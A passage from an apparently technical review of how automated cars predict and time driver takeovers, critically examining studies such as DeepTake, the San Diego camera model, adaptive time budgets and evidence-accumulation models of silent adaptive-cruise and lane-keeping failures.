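A model that starts predicting at the request can't help decide when to issue it, but it could help decide when to start the fallback. A car travelling at 120 km/h might issue a request seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. To stop in time at 4 m/s², it has to start braking no later than 2.8 seconds after the request, when the obstacle is 4.2 seconds away at that speed. If the model predicts two seconds after the request that the driver needs two more seconds, the driver would take over too late, so the car could start slowing down immediately.

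### Fitting the time budget to the driver

To time the request itself, the car has to predict the driver's takeover time in advance. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose adding a buffer to that prediction, $\hat T$, in seconds:

$$\text{time budget}=\begin{cases}\hat T+6.35 & \text{if }\hat T\le 3\\ \hat T+5.30 & \text{if }\hat T>3\end{cases}$$

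A driver with a predicted takeover time of two seconds would get 8.35 seconds of warning, and one predicted to take four seconds would get 9.30. The prediction has to come from a separate model. In their earlier review, Liang and colleagues rate traffic conditions, data from the automation, and steering and pedal sensors as the best-validated inputs for such a model.

The rule has a jump at three seconds. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, but one with a prediction of 3.1 gets only 8.40. A small prediction error can therefore leave a slightly slower driver with almost a second less. The study also fitted a straight line to the budgets that drivers preferred, which gives 7.9 seconds for a two-second takeover and 9.6 for a four-second one. The line has no jump and would probably be easier to defend.

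The buffers come from a simulator experiment with 57 people at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and issued a takeover request seven seconds before reaching a crash scene. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in a memory task. After each takeover, participants rated their performance and the risk, and said how many more or fewer seconds of warning they would have liked.

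Nobody crashed, but participants generally wanted more than seven seconds. As in Gold's experiments, they did worse in denser traffic, where they also felt less safe. Results were best with a buffer of five to six seconds, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be optimal.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Every takeover had the same seven-second budget, so a six-second buffer meant that the driver had responded within one second. Drivers with long buffers had responded quickly, and they may have done better because they were fast drivers. The experiment does not show that giving a slow driver a six-second buffer would produce the same result. It also could not test buffers longer than seven seconds.

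The adaptive rule came closer than a fixed seven-second budget to the budgets drivers said they wanted. The average gap was 13% smaller, and the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large gaps, was 16% smaller. Nobody drove with an adaptive budget, so these figures don't show whether it improves safety or comfort.

Even the 13% may overstate the benefit of adapting. The buffers were medians of drivers' preferences in the same experiment, which gave the rule an advantage over the seven-second budget, which was not fitted to them. Since most people wanted more time, a longer fixed budget would probably have matched their preferences better too. According to the study, Mercedes-Benz already gives drivers ten seconds. Under the adaptive rule, that is enough for any driver with a predicted takeover time of up to 4.7 seconds. A fairer test would compare the adaptive rule with the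 best fixed budget, using new drivers. Liang continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026).

### Late hazards, early requests and unfamiliar situations

An adaptive budget is useful only if the car detects the problem early enough. A car travelling at 100 km/h that detects an obstacle 150 m ahead has 5.4 seconds before reaching it. If the driver needs two seconds to take over, that leaves a buffer of 3.4 seconds. The review by Liang and colleagues describes an experiment in which four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. The car could stop itself within 129 m by braking at 3 m/s², which is the better option here.

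Liang and colleagues accept this limit and intend their rule mainly for situations that are not time-critical. They say that after a sudden cut-in the car should immediately issue a takeover request or take evasive action. Adaptive budgets therefore suit takeovers that a car can foresee, such as at the end of a mapped motorway section, but offer little help with the sudden events that cause the most dangerous takeovers.

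Issuing every request very early has its own cost, because many problems resolve themselves. Suppose that a car approaches 1,000 possible limits and needs the driver at only 300 of them, but cannot tell which until seven seconds before. Suppose also that a takeover fails 0.2% of the time with 15 seconds' notice and 0.6% with seven. Then the expected numbers of failures are

$$\text{early: }1{,}000\times 0.002=2\qquad\qquad\text{late: }300\times 0.006=1.8$$

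Each early takeover is three times as safe, but the early policy still produces slightly more failures and 700 needless interruptions. Repeated needless requests might also teach drivers to respond slowly, which would make the early policy even worse by comparison. *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, a simulator study with 70 participants, found that even seven seconds was too long for the simpler situations it tested.

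One compromise is to warn the driver early and issue the takeover request later, when the car's prediction is more certain. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited in the Delft study, tested the interval between two such signals. Drivers preferred seven seconds, while an interval of nine seconds led them to pay more attention to their other task.

Unfamiliar situations are harder to deal with, because the estimated probabilities are least reliable there. Suppose that a model gives a 0.2% chance of failure, but there is a 5% chance that the scene is unlike anything in its data and that the driver would then fail 20% of the time. The overall chance of failure is

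$$0.95\times 0.002+0.05\times 0.2\approx 1.2\%$$

This is more than twice the 0.5% threshold, so the car should stop, even though the model's own estimate favours a request. Almost all of the risk comes from the unfamiliar case, for which the 20% figure is little more than a guess.

The controller designed by Ríos Insua and colleagues does at least issue a warning when it observes conditions to which it had assigned a very low probability. But the warning does not directly change the choice between driving modes, which still depends on the same forecasts. A designer could make the controller more cautious after such a warning, for instance by raising the estimated chance of a failed takeover. The designer would again have to judge how far to raise it, because the car has no record of how drivers respond to a scene it has never encountered.

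## DeepTake and the San Diego camera model: learning takeovers from sensor data

Hwang's model started predicting only after the takeover request. Around 2020, several research groups trained programs to predict a takeover earlier, from sensor recordings of a driver who is still reading or texting. DeepTake, from the University of Virginia, used wearable sensors and a questionnaire in a simulator. A group at the University of California San Diego used cameras in a real car. Both date from 2021, and newer predictors have many of the same problems.

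### What DeepTake measured and predicted

In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) try to predict, before the car requests a takeover, whether the driver will respond, how quickly and how well. If the predicted takeover time is longer than the car could allow, they suggest that the car warn the driver to get less absorbed in the current activity.

The predictions use data from the ten seconds before the request. Eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks, for how long, and how large the pupils are. A wearable sensor measures the pulse and the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating and therefore with stress. The car supplies its speed, lane position, steering and pedal angles, and distance to the hazard. The program also receives the driver's gender, questionnaire scores for stress and workload, and current activity (talking, using a phone, reading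 or solving arithmetic problems).

These 21 features go into a small neural network with three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on if it is positive, and training adjusts the weights. The last layer gives a probability for each class. The researchers trained a separate network for each prediction and compared it with six other methods, the best of which was a regularized greedy forest, a combination of decision trees:

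| Prediction | Classes | DeepTake's accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Driver takes over before reaching the hazard, or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, or over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | High, medium or low, from the car's sideways movement | 83% | 82% |

DeepTake's big advantage was in predicting takeover time, which here ends when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel at once. When the researchers divided the times into five classes instead of three, accuracy fell to 77%.

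The quality label depends only on how far the car moves sideways. An obstacle blocks the car's lane and each lane is 3.5 m wide, so moving 3.5 to 7 m counts as high quality, 7 to 10 m as medium and less than 3.5 m as low. It doesn't account for whether the driver steered smoothly or checked that the next lane was free, and the simulated road had no surrounding traffic. A driver who braked and stopped safely behind the obstacle would get the lowest rating.

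The intention label is also ambiguous. Each participant went through 18 genuine alarms, 9 silent failures and 18 false alarms. A driver who saw that the road was clear and ignored a false alarm was apparently put in the same class as one who missed a real hazard. A prediction that the driver will not take over therefore does not necessarily mean the driver is unready.

The distance-to-hazard input may also include data from after the alarm. The alarm sounded about 140 m before the hazard, so distances recorded before it should be 140 m or more, but the paper lists values of 98 to 131 m. This may just be loose reporting, but if later data did get into the inputs, the reported accuracies are too high. In a silent failure, a real car would have no distance to use, because it would not have detected the hazard.

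### Making up extra examples of rare responses

Some classes contained fewer takeovers than others, so Pakdamanian and colleagues balanced them with SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which creates artificial examples of the rarer class. It takes a real example $x$, finds a similar one $x'$ from the same class and picks a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u\,(x'-x),\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

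Suppose two slow takeovers happened at 30 and 40 mph, with pupil sizes of 3 and 4 mm. With $u=0.5$, SMOTE adds a slow takeover at 35 mph with a pupil size of 3.5 mm.

This gives slow drivers more weight in training, but it adds no information about kinds of slow response that nobody recorded. If the only slow drivers in the data were reading, SMOTE cannot produce examples of drivers who have fallen asleep. The artificial examples also have to stay out of the test data, because they resemble the training examples and would make the test easier. The DeepTake paper does not make clear whether they did.

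### New takeovers or new drivers

Pakdamanian and colleagues describe their data as about two million observations, based on 2,560 sensor readings for each of 765 takeover opportunities. The data came from 17 people aged 18 to 30, after the researchers excluded three of the 20 they had recruited.

With so few people, it matters a great deal whether the model was tested on new drivers or only on new takeovers by the same drivers. The paper describes both. In one passage, the researchers randomly split the takeovers into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, which would put almost every driver in both the training and test data. In another, they use ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the drivers into ten groups and testing on each group after training on the other nine. It is unclear which procedure produced the accuracies in the table.

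To see how large the difference can be, suppose that five of ten drivers always respond quickly and the other five always respond slowly, for reasons no sensor detects. A network could learn to identify each driver from their resting pulse and questionnaire answers, and memorise whether that driver is fast. It would then correctly predict response speed in every new takeover by these ten people, but in only half of takeovers by strangers.

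DeepTake's inputs would make this kind of recognition easy, because a driver's gender stays the same between takeovers and their stress score changes little, if at all. Identifying the driver would also help, as it did when Gold gave each driver a personal offset.

A test on familiar drivers is relevant to a car that has already recorded many takeovers by its owner. It is weak evidence of how well the car would predict the first takeover by a new owner or a friend who borrows the car. Even for the familiar owner, a random split makes the test easier than real use, because the training data can include takeovers from a few minutes before and after the one being tested.

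### From camera images to a number of seconds

The San Diego group predicted takeover time in seconds instead of classes, and its drivers did not have to wear sensors. *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls* (2021) reports 1,375 takeovers by 89 people in a real car. *Safe Control Transitions*, a 2023 follow-up by Greer, Deo and colleagues, describes the setting as a test track in Iowa without other traffic. A Tesla Model S kept its lane at 30 mph while participants did one of eight activities, including talking to a passenger, texting, reading, counting coins and sitting with their eyes closed. The car then requested a takeover and switched off its automation at the same moment.

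The model turns camera images into a takeover time in three steps:

1. Image-recognition networks examine each frame from cameras that show the driver's face, hands and feet. They estimate where the driver is looking, where each hand and foot is, and what the driver is holding. The results are probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the driver is looking at their lap.
2. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences, combines these probabilities over successive frames. It can therefore distinguish a hand moving towards the wheel from one moving away.
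3. The model estimates how long the driver will need to look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and put a foot on the pedals. The longest of the three is the predicted takeover time.

The model repeats the calculation as new frames arrive, so the car always has a current estimate when it has to choose between requesting a takeover and stopping.

Greer and colleagues point out that converting images into a few probabilities first yields features that do not depend on the camera's position, so a model can learn from cars with different camera layouts. But mistakes in this first step carry over into the prediction. In their best camera views, the networks located the left hand correctly 79% of the time and the right hand 90%, and identified held objects 72% to 75% of the time. When the researchers used the same kind of features to estimate how ready a driver looked to human raters, gaze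 alone worked better than gaze and hands together, possibly because the hand recognition was too unreliable.

On test data, the takeover-time predictions were off by 0.91 seconds on average. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation would be about 1.14 seconds, and a driver predicted to take three seconds would take more than five seconds about 4% of the time. Since real takeover times are skewed, the true share could be higher. The paper does not state whether the test drivers also appeared in the training data.

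The San Diego researchers got more training examples out of each recording by shifting the takeover request later. Suppose a driver takes three seconds to respond. One second after the request, the driver has put down the phone but has not yet reached the wheel, and needs two more seconds. Treating that moment as a new request gives the model an example of a driver who is halfway ready, a state that is scarce in the original data because every request interrupted an activity. *Predicting Take-over Time for Autonomous Driving with Real-World Data* (Rangesh, Deo and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on the enlarged dataset did better than models trained on the original one. However, shifting the request later can only create shorter takeover times, so the method adds no information about the slowest drivers.

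Even a perfect prediction of takeover time might reveal little about how well the person will drive. Greer and colleagues measured how much the car's speed and lane position changed in the five seconds after the request. Drivers who took longer to respond changed speed slightly more, but takeover time was unrelated to how far they strayed from the lane centre. The speed measure is noisy because some people braked to a stop. There was also no hazard on the track, so the study didn't test whether the model could distinguish a driver who looked at a hazard and understood it from one who looked at it and did nothing, as some drivers did in the Swedish test-track experiments.

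### How 84% accuracy can miss most bad takeovers

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested their model on drivers who were not in its training data. They combined two simulator experiments at the University of Michigan, which gave them 828 takeovers by 129 students. Participants were doing a memory task on a tablet when the takeover request came. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on gaze, pulse, skin conductance and the driving situation. They tried 1 to 30 seconds of data from before the request and recommended 3 seconds.

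They classified a takeover as bad if it ended in a collision or if one of several measures, such as reaction time or acceleration, was more than two standard deviations worse than average. This gave 109 bad takeovers and 719 good ones. The forest was 84.3% accurate, but always predicting "good" would have been 86.8% accurate.

Accuracy is misleading here because the good takeovers dominate it. Precision and recall look at the bad takeovers instead. Precision is the share of the program's warnings that are right, and recall is the share of bad takeovers that it catches. If $TP$ is the number of bad takeovers it flags, $FP$ the number of good ones it flags by mistake and $FN$ the number of bad ones it misses, then

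$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A program that flagged every takeover in this dataset would have 100% recall but only 13% precision, and its F1 would be 0.23.

Du and colleagues report a precision of 64.5%, a recall of 63.9% and an F1 of 64.0%. It would be natural to conclude that the forest caught nearly two-thirds of the bad takeovers, but the numbers do not allow this. With 109 bad takeovers, that precision and recall would mean an accuracy of about 91%, not 84.3%. They do fit if the researchers averaged each measure over the good and bad classes. Let $r$ be the recall for bad takeovers and $g$ the recall for good ones. Then

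$$\frac{r+g}{2}=0.639,\qquad \frac{109r+719g}{828}=0.843$$

which gives $r\approx 0.36$ and $g\approx 0.92$. On this reading, the forest caught about 39 of the 109 bad takeovers and gave about 60 false warnings. Its F1 for bad takeovers alone was about 0.38.

The forest still did better than always predicting "good", which would give an averaged F1 of only 0.46. But much of what it learned was about the situation. Its averaged F1 was 0.611 with only the traffic density, the type of manoeuvre and the time budget as inputs. Eye tracking raised it to 0.615, and pulse and skin conductance to 0.640. Gold's equations used much the same information about the situation without any sensors on the driver.

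This result is not directly comparable with DeepTake's, though it looks much worse. Du and colleagues gave everyone the same type of task, at two levels of difficulty, so their program could not rely on differences between tasks such as talking and reading. Their definition also made bad takeovers rare, whereas DeepTake's quality classes depend on fixed distances. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the programs themselves without testing both on the same new drivers.

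### Predicting an average instead of a driver

In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), Ayoub, Du and colleagues trained XGBoost on the mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues had collected, rather than on sensor recordings. They excluded the longest mean time as an outlier. The most useful inputs were the urgency of the situation, the time budget, the participants' average age and whether they were holding a device.

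Ayoub and colleagues' model had a typical error of 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.89 for linear regression. Gold's equation had the same typical error as the model, but it predicted individual takeovers in one type of emergency. Ayoub and colleagues predicted group averages, which vary less than individual takeovers, but they covered a much wider range of situations. They suggest using their model as a baseline and adjusting it for each driver.

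The errors were largest for averages above four seconds, where they matter most. The typical error was 0.47 seconds for the 453 averages of four seconds or less. If all the published errors come from the same set of predictions, the typical error for the other 66 must have been about 1.9 seconds.

This dataset contains averages from studies, so its training and test data can be separated by study but not by individual driver. Two averages from one study often share a simulator, a group of participants and a way of measuring takeover time, so having one in the training data makes the other easier to predict. Ayoub and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation but do not report keeping each study's results in the same fold. Their test may therefore overstate how well the model would predict the results of a new experiment.

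### Newer predictors and shared datasets

In *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, Kim and Jo (2026) tried to identify drivers who would need more than four seconds to take over. In their simulator, 26 people each took over three times, once while drinking water, once while texting and once while watching the road. Of the 78 takeovers, 25 took longer than four seconds. They trained a random forest on the activity, gaze, age, gender, driving experience and answers to a questionnaire about driving habits. For each driver, they trained the model on the other 25 and tested it on that driver, using SMOTE only on the training data.

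Their published scores translate into these numbers of takeovers:

| Inputs | Slow takeovers caught (of 25) | False warnings (of 53) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 11 | 12 | 67% | 0.46 |
| Best 10 | 17 | 10 | 77% | 0.65 |
| Activity only | 23 | 28 | 62% | 0.61 |
| None (never warn) | 0 | 0 | 68% | 0 |

The 77% accuracy is probably too optimistic. Kim and Jo removed one input at a time and kept the most accurate set, but they chose that set using the same drivers they used for the final score. With only 78 takeovers, some sets will do well by chance. The other sets' accuracy ranged from 59% to 76%. A fairer test would choose the inputs first and then try them on a larger group of new drivers.

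A model that uses only the driver's activity may be more useful than the best model, which uses ten inputs. It flagged 51 takeovers, almost exactly the number in which people were drinking or texting, so it probably warns everyone who is not watching the road. It caught six more slow takeovers than the ten-input model but gave 18 more false warnings. It is therefore the better choice if missing a slow takeover is more than three times as bad as a false warning, which seems likely.

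Kim and Jo describe two other recent predictors. Liang and colleagues trained one with CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, and found that the most informative input was how much spare mental capacity drivers felt they had. Drivers reported this after the takeover, so a car could not use it to decide when to request one. Chen and colleagues used XGBoost and improved their model's fit by adding eye-tracking measures of how drivers scanned the scene.

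Progress has been slow partly because researchers have had little shared data. *ViE-Take*, which introduces a camera-based dataset on drivers' emotions, lists only three earlier public datasets on takeover performance. One is the collection of averages that Ayoub and colleagues used, and the other two have 28 and 20 participants.

TD2D (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is larger. It covers 500 cases from 50 drivers of different ages, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and ten secondary tasks. Each case includes takeover performance, workload, eye movements and physiological signals such as pulse. The simulated car was at Level 2, so these drivers were distracted when they should have been supervising. The Delft group has also released the data from its time-budget experiment, under the title *Data underlying the research on driver takeover responses in conditionally automated driving*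 (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025).

With public data, researchers can compare programs on the same drivers. They could also train a program on one dataset and test it on the other, which would be a much harder test than holding out a few drivers from the same laboratory. But neither dataset is large enough to study very rare responses. If one takeover in a hundred is dangerously late, TD2D would contain about five late takeovers.

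### Drivers, activities and emergencies outside the data

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025), which covers 143 papers, concludes that models trained mainly on simulator data generalize poorly to real roads and that researchers still do not account well for differences between people. Testing a model on new drivers addresses only part of this problem, because they usually resemble the drivers it was trained on. Everyone in the Michigan experiments was a student aged 18 to 38, and Kim and Jo's oldest participant was 53. None of these experiments deliberately included people who were drunk or very sleepy. The San Diego drivers who closed their eyes had been told to, which is very different from falling asleep.

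The results also leave out people for whom the sensors did not work. Kim and Jo excluded 15 of their 46 participants because the eye tracker failed to record usable data. A car has to work with whoever is driving, so it needs a rule for what to do when it can't track the driver's eyes.

An unfamiliar activity could be a particular problem for programs that receive the activity as a category. In Kim and Jo's best model, the activity accounted for 53% of the importance of all the inputs, but the only categories were drinking, texting and watching the road, so feeding a baby would not fit any of them. The San Diego model might cope better, because it could still detect that the driver's eyes were off the road and hands off the wheel. This still needs testing, which researchers could do by leaving one activity out of the training data. TD2D, with its ten tasks, would suit this.

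They could do the same with emergencies. Du and colleagues used eight types of event in their first experiment, including a swerving vehicle and missing lane markings, but split the training and test data by driver, not by event. Training on seven types and testing on the eighth would show how the program performs on a type of event absent from its training data. DeepTake's participants went through 45 takeover situations based on only five types, and Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that performance might differ in other scenarios. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) argues that predictors that do not update after training may be unreliable when a driver responds unusually or the hazard is new.

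DeepTake's design offers no protection in such cases. The probabilities from its last layer always add up to 100%, and no class is reserved for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The network could therefore predict with high confidence that a driver will respond within 2.6 seconds, even if its training data included no comparable driver or situation.

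## Modelling drivers when automation fails without warning

Recording more drivers and more kinds of emergency helps only partly, because a car will eventually encounter a situation that nobody recorded. Some researchers instead model the steps between seeing a hazard and acting on it, hoping that these steps stay the same in new situations. They have applied this approach to silent failures in particular.

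When automation does not detect its own failure, the car cannot use a driver model to respond at that moment, so these models are mainly tools for designers. In a simulation, a designer can make the automation fail at thousands of points along a road and count how often the simulated driver steps in soon enough. If the driver does so too rarely, the car needs a backup system or a lower speed limit, or should not offer the feature on that road.

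### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Evidence accumulation is a theory of how people make quick decisions from uncertain information. A driver gathers noisy evidence that something is wrong, the total rises, and the driver acts when it reaches a threshold. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, use this equation for braking:

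$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,\varepsilon(t)-m+\nu(t),\qquad \varepsilon(t)=\text{actual looming}-\text{expected looming}$$

- $A$ is the accumulated evidence. It starts at 0, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1.
- $\varepsilon$ is the unexpected part of the looming. If the car ahead is growing in view exactly as the driver expected, $\varepsilon$ is zero.
- $k$ is the gain, which sets how much each unit of unexpected looming counts.
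- $m$ stands for all other evidence for or against braking. A positive value holds the driver back, and a negative one pushes the driver towards braking.
- $\nu$ is random noise, whose size $\sigma$ determines how much the response varies from one occasion to the next.

To see what the equation implies, suppose that the driver expects a steady gap, so that all looming counts, and set $m$ and the noise to zero. Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, and adding it up over time gives

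$$A(t)=k\ln\frac{d_0}{d(t)}$$

where $d_0$ is the gap at the start and $d(t)$ the gap now. The driver therefore brakes when the gap has shrunk to $e^{-1/k}$ of its original length. With $k=2.7$, which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated from five earlier experiments on manual driving, that is 69%.

| | Fast approach | Slow approach |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | 40 m | 40 m |
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 4 m/s |
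| TTC at the start | 4 s | 10 s |
| Driver brakes after | 1.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Looming at that moment | 0.36 per second | 0.14 per second |

No single reaction time fits both approaches. A fixed two seconds would be 0.8 seconds too long for the fast approach and 1.1 seconds too short for the slow one. A fixed looming threshold would also fail, because the driver in the slow approach has watched the looming for longer and brakes at a much lower level of it. Noise also has more time to build up in a slow approach, so response times should vary more, as they do in real takeovers.

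### When adaptive cruise control stops braking

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested the equation on 49 drivers in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. The drivers followed a van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, and then for another 25 minutes with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which also slows down to stay 2.5 seconds behind the van.

The van braked six times in each drive, slowing at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s² depending on the driver's group. In the ACC drive, the ACC did not respond the third and sixth times and gave no warning, so the car continued at 100 km/h. The driver's only practical response was to brake, because there was a barrier beside the single lane.

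With both systems, drivers braked sooner when the van braked harder. They braked later with ACC than with ordinary cruise control, and later in the first ACC failure than in the second. The researchers proposed two explanations for the delay and modelled each.

In the *looming prediction model*, drivers expect the ACC to brake, so they expect the looming they would see if it were working properly. Only the difference between actual and expected looming counts as evidence. If the van is looming at 0.20 per second and the driver expects 0.12, the evidence comes from the remaining 0.08. With ordinary cruise control, the driver expects no looming, so the full 0.20 counts.

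In the *lower gain model*, drivers expect nothing in particular but have become less alert while the ACC controls the car's speed. All of the looming counts, but each unit counts for less because the gain $k$ is lower.

The researchers first fitted the equation to the drive with ordinary cruise control, which gave $k=4.8$, $m=0.025$ and $\sigma=0.16$. The looming prediction model used the same values for the ACC failures. The lower gain model needed a new gain of 1.6, fitted to the failures.

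These values imply a large delay. If the van brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the noise is zero, a gain of 4.8 gives a brake reaction time of about 2.8 seconds for ordinary cruise control, and a gain of 1.6 gives about 4.5 seconds for an ACC failure. A driver who did nothing would hit the van after 6.3 seconds. If the van braked to a standstill, the driver using ordinary cruise control could avoid it by braking at 3.8 m/s², while the driver whose ACC failed would need 6.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

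Neither model was clearly better. Both predicted the average reaction times in the ACC failures fairly well. The lower gain model scored 260.4 on the Akaike information criterion, against 266.4 for the looming prediction model. This criterion rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. The difference means that these data support the lower gain model about 20 times more strongly, seemingly mainly because the looming prediction model predicted too narrow a spread of reaction times.

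That narrowness may arise because the looming prediction model assumes that every driver knows exactly how the ACC brakes. These drivers had little practice with it, and none used ACC in their own car. Giving simulated drivers different and imperfect expectations would spread out their reaction times. One problem with the lower gain model is that the researchers did not measure alertness, and a short drive may not have reduced it much. The model also predicts that the delay shrinks markedly when the van brakes harder. The data showed a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

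The drivers' reports favour an explanation based on expectation. When asked what had first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 said that the ACC had not dealt with the situation as they expected, and 12 said that the van had come closer than it should have. Nine had not noticed a failure. The drivers gave these answers after the drive, so the answers warrant the same caution as those of the Swedish test-track drivers.

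With the looming prediction model, a designer could also predict drivers' responses to an ACC failure from manual driving data and the ACC's normal braking pattern, without exposing drivers to a failure. With $k=4.8$, and $m$ and the noise at zero, the driver brakes when the gap is 19% shorter than it would have been with a working ACC. An ACC that normally brakes late should therefore make its driver slower to notice a failure, because the driver is used to the gap shrinking. The lower gain model does not predict this, so an experiment that varied how late the ACC brakes could help to distinguish the two models.

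The equation also suggests how expectation could have delayed the drivers on the Swedish test track. If they expected the car to swerve at the last moment, nothing they saw before then would have been evidence of a failure.

### Lane-keeping failures of different severity

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied steering over a much wider range of failures. Twenty people at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it followed a bend at 8 m/s (18 mph). Partway round, the automation began to steer slightly wrong and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The participants had to notice, pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over, and steer back. Each did 192 trials of 15 seconds.

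The researchers measured severity by the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the road edge if nobody acted. This time ranged from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds across 28 kinds of failure. In half of the trials, participants also did a mental task that left their eyes free. They listened to letters, pressed a button when they heard a target letter and kept count.

Mole and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the takeovers. For an undistracted driver, its average time to lane crossing at takeover is

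$$\text{TLC}_{\text{takeover}}=0.33+0.36\times\text{TLC}_{\text{failure}}$$

Subtracting this from the time to lane crossing at the failure gives the reaction time. For the four failures that each participant met repeatedly, the fitted equations give:

| Time to lane crossing at failure | Reaction time | Time to lane crossing at takeover | First turn of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 32° |
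| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 20° |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 14° |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 12° |

Reaction time varied fivefold, although the people and the task were the same. Drivers took over with more time to spare when the drift was slow, so they were not waiting for a fixed safety margin. Mole and colleagues point out that evidence accumulation would produce this pattern, because a small error over a long time adds up to as much as a large error over a short time.

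The letter task delayed takeovers by about 0.2 seconds on average in these four conditions. It also made drivers steer about 12% less for a given safety margin. A later takeover normally requires a sharper turn, so the two effects nearly cancelled out and the average steering angle hardly changed. Comparing steering angles alone would have made the task look harmless.

Differences between takeovers by the same driver accounted for about 61% of the spread in safety margins, and differences between drivers for about 35%. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if a model used each driver's exact average.

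Participants left the road in only nine trials (0.25%), but Mole and colleagues used the fitted model to estimate the risk for new drivers. They counted a takeover as too late if it came less than half a second before the car would reach the road edge. When the automation fails two seconds before the car would reach the edge, the model predicts that 1.3% of undistracted drivers' takeovers and 4.4% of distracted drivers' takeovers will be too late. A car that stops turning reaches the edge in about 2.7 seconds on a typical British motorway bend at 70 mph, and in about 1.6 seconds on a rural bend at 60 mph.

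Nobody has checked these predictions on real roads, and the researchers consider them a best case. The participants knew that failures were coming, had nothing else to look at and met no traffic. If surprise delayed drivers by one more second, the car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of failures on the two example bends. The result therefore depends far more on how surprised drivers are, which the experiment did not test, than on the distraction it tested.

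The model also predicts poorly for the mildest failures, where its predicted risk stops falling as the drift gets slower because the fitted spread of responses keeps widening. Mole and colleagues find this implausible and suspect that the spread has an upper limit, which they could not observe because each trial ended after 15 seconds.

### Takeovers compared with manual emergencies

If drivers respond to automation failures much as they do to any emergency, researchers can use decades of work on manual driving. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed 83 papers on takeovers and 60 on driver models. They concluded that drivers respond similarly in takeovers and manual emergencies, but later in takeovers.

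Their clearest evidence is the effect of the time budget. Across the takeover studies, each extra second of time budget added 0.27 seconds to the takeover time, close to Gold's 0.33. In manual rear-end emergencies, the increase is 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. In both settings, response times vary more when the average is slower, and drivers with less time are more likely to brake than to steer.

The accumulation equation gives a similar number. In an approach at constant speed, a driver with $k=2.7$ brakes after 31% of the initial TTC, so each extra second of initial TTC adds 0.31 seconds before braking. The match is encouraging because the gain $k$ came from manual driving, but it does not extend to every failure. Mole and colleagues' drivers added 0.64 seconds for each extra second, perhaps because a slow drift is harder to notice than a takeover request or an obstacle.

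The review found little research on silent failures. In one study, automation switched off after drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. They needed 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Results on age, trust and fatigue were inconsistent, so a modeller has little basis for adjusting the equation to a particular person.

McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues at Texas A&M University and Virginia Tech studied platooning, in which automated cars follow each other closely. For *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), they put 64 drivers in a simulated platoon at 65 mph, one second behind the car in front. That car either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled vehicle. Only half of the drivers got an alert.

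Takeover time clearly depended on how urgent the situation was. Median takeover times were longer without an alert in every condition, but the differences were not statistically significant. The drivers had instructions to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, which the researchers call a best case for silent failures. The researchers also excluded 11 of the 256 drives because they ended in crashes, so the results cover only drives in which the driver avoided a crash.

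### Does the mechanism carry over to new emergencies?

The main argument for modelling how people build up evidence is that this process should be the same in situations nobody has recorded, whereas a fitted curve summarises only the situations in its data. Mole and colleagues' curve, for example, gives implausible results at the edge of its own data. But a model of the mechanism also has parameters whose values have to be set.

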